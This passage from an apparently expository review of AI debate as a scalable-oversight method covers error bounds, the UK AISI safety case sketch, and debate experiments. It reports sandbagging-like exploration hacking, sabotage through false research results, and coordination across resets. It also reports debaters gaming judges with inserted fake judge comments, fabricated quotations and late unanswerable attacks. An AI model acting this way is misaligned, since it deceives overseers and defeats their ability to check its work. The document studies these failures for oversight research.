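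### How wrong verdicts multiply

Lechner and colleagues also prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more wrong answers. Suppose one question keeps coming up, and the debaters have 40 possible arguments. If the true answer is yes, exactly one argument convinces the judge, whichever debater uses it, and if the true answer is no, none does. The debaters cooperate, so each debate can test two arguments. If the judge is reliable, they can test all 40 in 20 debates. By alternating between yes and no, they make ten mistakes in those debates, and the debate learning dimension is 10.

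Now suppose that up to k verdicts may be wrong. An argument that has failed once could still be the convincing one, so the debaters can rule it out only after it has failed k + 1 times. If every verdict is no, ruling out all 40 arguments takes 20(k + 1) debates. Until then, yes and no both remain possible, so the answer the debaters have given more often may be false. If they follow a fixed strategy, the judge's errors can therefore cause them to make at least 10(k + 1) mistakes, or d(k + 1) for dimension d.

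| Wrong verdicts allowed | Mistakes that debaters can be forced to make, at least | Mistakes in ordinary online learning, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 110 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10,010 | 1,110 |

The last column is for a problem of the same dimension, where a learner who sees k wrong answers makes at most about k + √(kd) + d mistakes, with the constants in the bound set to 1. In the bottom row, at least half the debaters' answers are wrong, even though at most one verdict in 20 is wrong.

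Randomising does not help much. For debaters who randomise, the published proof gives a lower bound of kd − 1/4 mistakes on average, but it treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely however many arguments have failed, when each failure makes "no" a little more likely. Correcting for this roughly halves the bound, which is still proportional to kd.

The damage never grows faster than that. Debaters can run 4k copies of the best learning strategy, answer by majority vote, and pick one copy at random to conduct each debate and receive its verdict. At most k copies ever receive a wrong verdict, so those copies cannot outvote the rest by themselves. This method makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

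These errors do so much harm because they always make the judge miss the one argument that matters. If the judge instead missed the convincing argument at random 5% of the time, two attempts would both fail only one time in 400.

But even randomly timed errors can prevent learning if they all favour the same side. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the same answer is true for every question, and each question has four possible pairs of arguments, one of which misleads the judge. Debaters who argue at random get a correct verdict three quarters of the time. If they always give the answer that most past verdicts support, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the false answer replaces a randomly chosen third of the verdicts, exactly half of all verdicts are correct (3/4 × 2/3). The verdicts then carry no information, and half of the debaters'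 answers are wrong.

People's mistakes are often biased in one direction. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests human judges for four weaknesses that a debater could exploit, including a preference for jargon and for length.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

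A debate protocol can protect against systematic errors by letting the challenger correct some of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, the challenger chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of all possible questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, the challenger can replace the human answer with any answer.

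An honest challenger can mark the questions that people get wrong, so a proponent can no longer win by exploiting those errors, but a dishonest challenger can mark questions that people get right. If both debaters have unlimited computing time, the proponent can therefore win exactly when it has an argument that survives any set of errors of size ε.

The challenger cannot write down its rule for every possible question, so the overseers save a copy of it at the start. They ask the copy about each question as it comes up, resetting it each time so that its answers follow one fixed rule. They also ask it random questions to check that it does not mark too many. This method requires the challenger to have worked out in advance where human judgement fails, which could be very hard.

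The share ε also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but a skilled debater could steer every debate into that 1%. The overseers can see from the trained debaters' behaviour which questions come up, but they would still have to show that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers to compare with. One reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, though this sets ε by what is practical rather than what is safe. The same commenter objected that the questions relevant to a narrow claim may all fit within the fraction ε that the challenger can mark. Suppose there are a million possible questions and the challenger may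 mark 1% of them. If the proponent's argument depends on 500 questions, the challenger can overrule every one, and even a true claim loses. The protocol as written allows this because the challenger chooses what to mark after seeing the claim.

### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The 2025 sketch from UK AISI is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Its argument has four steps:

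- training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the debate game;
- at such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers only rarely;
- continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use;
- the agent cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Theorems about debate mainly support the second step, and only if arguments are stable and human judgement is good enough. The other three steps need different evidence.

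For the first step, UK AISI offers only weak evidence that training can find the equilibrium. Fast methods exist for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far larger. A model might also engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them. For example, a challenger might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One possible test for exploration hacking by the proponent is to keep the proponent fixed and train the challenger further. If the proponent's reward hardly falls, the proponent was probably not exploration hacking. UK AISI does not yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and calls this a major gap.

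The sketch also assumes that random errors in human judgement cancel out during training, so that only systematic errors matter. Lechner and colleagues' results do not contradict this, but they show how much systematic errors can matter. In the example with 40 arguments, training on verdicts that were at least 95% correct left half the answers wrong. Asking people to judge every debate would cost too much, so a model predicts their judgements, and it must also not misrepresent them.

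The last step requires a low-stakes setting, where a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, sends out a single research paper, and is then reset. The company uses the paper only if several debates all find it sound. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in that time and one in 1,000 is bad. It then takes ten bad actions on average, so the safety case fails if ten are enough to sabotage the research. It also fails if the agent can coordinate across resets. UK AISI expects that the most dangerous systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not control what else a debate conveys, since debaters can choose which true things to mention and how to frame them.

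UK AISI concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The critique *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that such safety case sketches depart from established practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, not just to justify the system once it is built.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who include three of the sketch's four authors, point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that breaking a hard question into parts still leaves some parts on which human experts disagree. They also argue that existing debate protocols cannot properly combine correlated evidence. Prover-estimator debate has this weakness when several tests are written with the same misunderstanding. In a safety case, many otherwise sound papers might rely on the same mistaken theory of how models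 behave.

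## What debate experiments have found

Experiments are needed to answer three questions that the theorems about debate leave open: whether a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, whether judges rule correctly on the point in dispute, and whether more capable debaters lead to more accurate verdicts. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Debate usually helps a judge who cannot see a text that the debaters can quote. But the theorems are about a judge who can see everything but lacks the computing power to work out the answer. Experiments closer to that case have given mixed results.

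### When the judge cannot see the evidence

In 2018, Irving and colleagues had a judge classify images from a few pixels. The judge was right more often when debaters chose the pixels than when the pixels were picked at random. Irving and colleagues did not compare debate with a single agent choosing the pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* adds that comparison, with a judge who sees 4 of an image's 36 cells.

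When the judge had trained only on random cells, debaters gave the right answer more often than consultants on all six sets of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. A consultant could search for rare selections that fooled the judge, and an opponent made this harder. But averaging the judge's verdicts over all possible random selections worked almost as well as debate. Debate lost its advantage once the judge had trained on the cells that the players actually chose. For handwritten digits, consultants were then right 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.4% to 94.1% for debaters in two-turn debates and less than 89% in four-turn debates. In this experiment, debate seems to have helped mainly when the judge hadn't been trained to handle selected evidence.

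Later studies used questions about long stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters were people, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models also helped, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, but Julian Michael, an author of the 2023 study, pointed out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up with a better calibrated judge,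 found that training a model to debate itself raised the judge's accuracy by four points.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage for the judge.

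A judge who can check a few facts is closer to the judge in the theorems. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a test with 106 questions about fictional worlds. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated each question with a page-long description of the world in front of them. The judge saw only the transcript, but could ask another model a fixed number of times whether the description supported a statement. This is how often the dishonest debater won:

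| Questions the judge could ask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as large as the debaters (70B) | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Smaller judge (8B) | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. (The 0% comes from only 39 debates, the other figures from 318 each.) The larger judge's new errors mostly arose when it asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the other model wrongly answered no. The smaller judge's new errors usually arose when it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then sided with that debater. Bisection prevents this second mistake because its rules determine which step the judge checks and what the result means, whereas in this experiment the judge had to decide both.

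### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge sees a problem and the proponent's solution and must decide whether the solution is correct. The tasks are programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. A second copy of the proponent's model acts as challenger and either agrees or disagrees with the solution.

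| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy | Verdicts the judge had checked (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
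| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The gain is measured in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution instead of summarising what the debaters had said.

Debate helped in the first three pairings, though the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. In all three, the challenger was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the challenger said. In the last two pairings, the challenger was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a challenger.

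Macro-F1 depends on the balance between accepting and rejecting as well as on accuracy. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 50, while one who accepts nine in ten at random scores about 40, although both are right half the time. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept, so part of debate's gain may come from better balance. The rest comes from accuracy. In the first three pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions under debate than under consultancy and rejected about as many correct ones, which would add about four or five points of accuracy if correct and wrong solutions were equally common.

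The challenger in this format can agree with the proponent, and both can win. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up by the same researchers, a reader objected that the format was a "scaffolded grader", not an adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. A judge can rely on a challenger that has no reason to lie, but the theorems must also hold for a challenger that gains by defeating true claims. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also reports that the researchers abandoned three datasets because the labels for correct answers were too unreliable.

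In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), models debated questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did no better or worse against the judge. This suggests that a good judge can withstand strong debaters, but it doesn't show that stronger debaters help.

### People who start with the wrong belief

Judges in the 2023 study had no strong opinion at the start, which the paper lists as a limitation. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Their five experiments, with 507 people, covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements,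 read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. No text was hidden from the judge, so the judge's main disadvantage was a lack of expertise.

The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but barely changed after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after, and 92 people guessing at random would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The consultancy figures are consistent with 39 correct choices out of 80 at the end, and chance could easily produce the difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy. The experiment is better evidence that debate can weaken a false belief than that it leads people to the truth.

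Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges without giving them a prior belief. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. They then had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all the judges on a panel were the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. This counts against the assumption that truth is easier to argue, although the effect reversed in panels of different models.

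### Training models by debate

A judge who rules well on untrained debaters' arguments may do badly once the debaters have been trained to win. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge can solve about 67% of these problems itself. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

The proponent's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a challenger and 74.7% with one, while a model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. After the peak, the proponent trained without a challenger became less accurate, even as the judge approved more and more of its solutions. It had learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or the challenger's, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a challenger, accuracy stayed near its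 peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points when there is no answer key to show when to stop training.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, a rebuttal by the proponent improved the results further. But the challenger had learned to make up quotations from the solution, and it easily swayed the judge.

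Two further tests bear on whether truth has an advantage. In the first, the researchers instructed the proponent to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction and restored its accuracy, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. In the second, they rewarded a challenger for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. A separate test showed that the model could learn to recognise wrong solutions, so convincing this judge was evidently harder than knowing the correct verdict.

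Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026, *Research update*) trained Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge, and the challenger exploited the judge more severely. The proponent's accuracy rose more under debate than under consultancy, but the challenger learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the challenger first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proponent could no longer reply. The researchers did only one training run for each format and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

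It is unclear how much training improves a challenger. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates training by generating many solutions, critiques and rebuttals and selecting those that do best with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles before a weaker judge. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, and adding a challenger prevented this. The theorems assume a challenger that plays its best, but also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference here, though a small gain could have gone unnoticed with so few problems. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

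A challenger that makes up flaws is less of a problem if another model checks its criticism. Shao and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in training for mathematical reasoning, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls this method "debate-like", though the method does not divide the dispute into ever smaller ones.

### Debates that narrow the dispute

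In most of these experiments, the judge weighs the whole exchange. Anthropic (2023) chose this deliberately for its debates, which had no tree of claims and did not require the judge to focus on a single point. It expected this to make debate less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely laborious to resolve. In bisection, finding the bad step ends the dispute. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, however, the judge ruled on the final answer, so even after the challenger had exposed a bad step, the judge might have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong.

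The debates between people at OpenAI in 2019 narrowed the dispute round by round, but they ran into obfuscated arguments. Among experiments with language models, Guan and Hou's attempt to train prover-estimator debate comes closest to doing this. In their experiment, a stronger model replaced human judgement at the end of each debate.

Training had almost no effect. With a model of one billion parameters, the challenger's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the proponent hardly changed its behaviour. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate with the three-billion model, the parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the challenger put almost every probability near 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone does not explain it. Because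 the models were small and the debates shallow, their evidence cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of scale. They also did not test arguments with deliberately hidden errors, so the experiment does not show whether the protocol can handle obfuscation.

None of these experiments used bisection or measured how much a judge has to read as a computation gets longer, and we know of no test with current models that has done either. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the later rebuttals added little, but the judge still had to read the entire solution.
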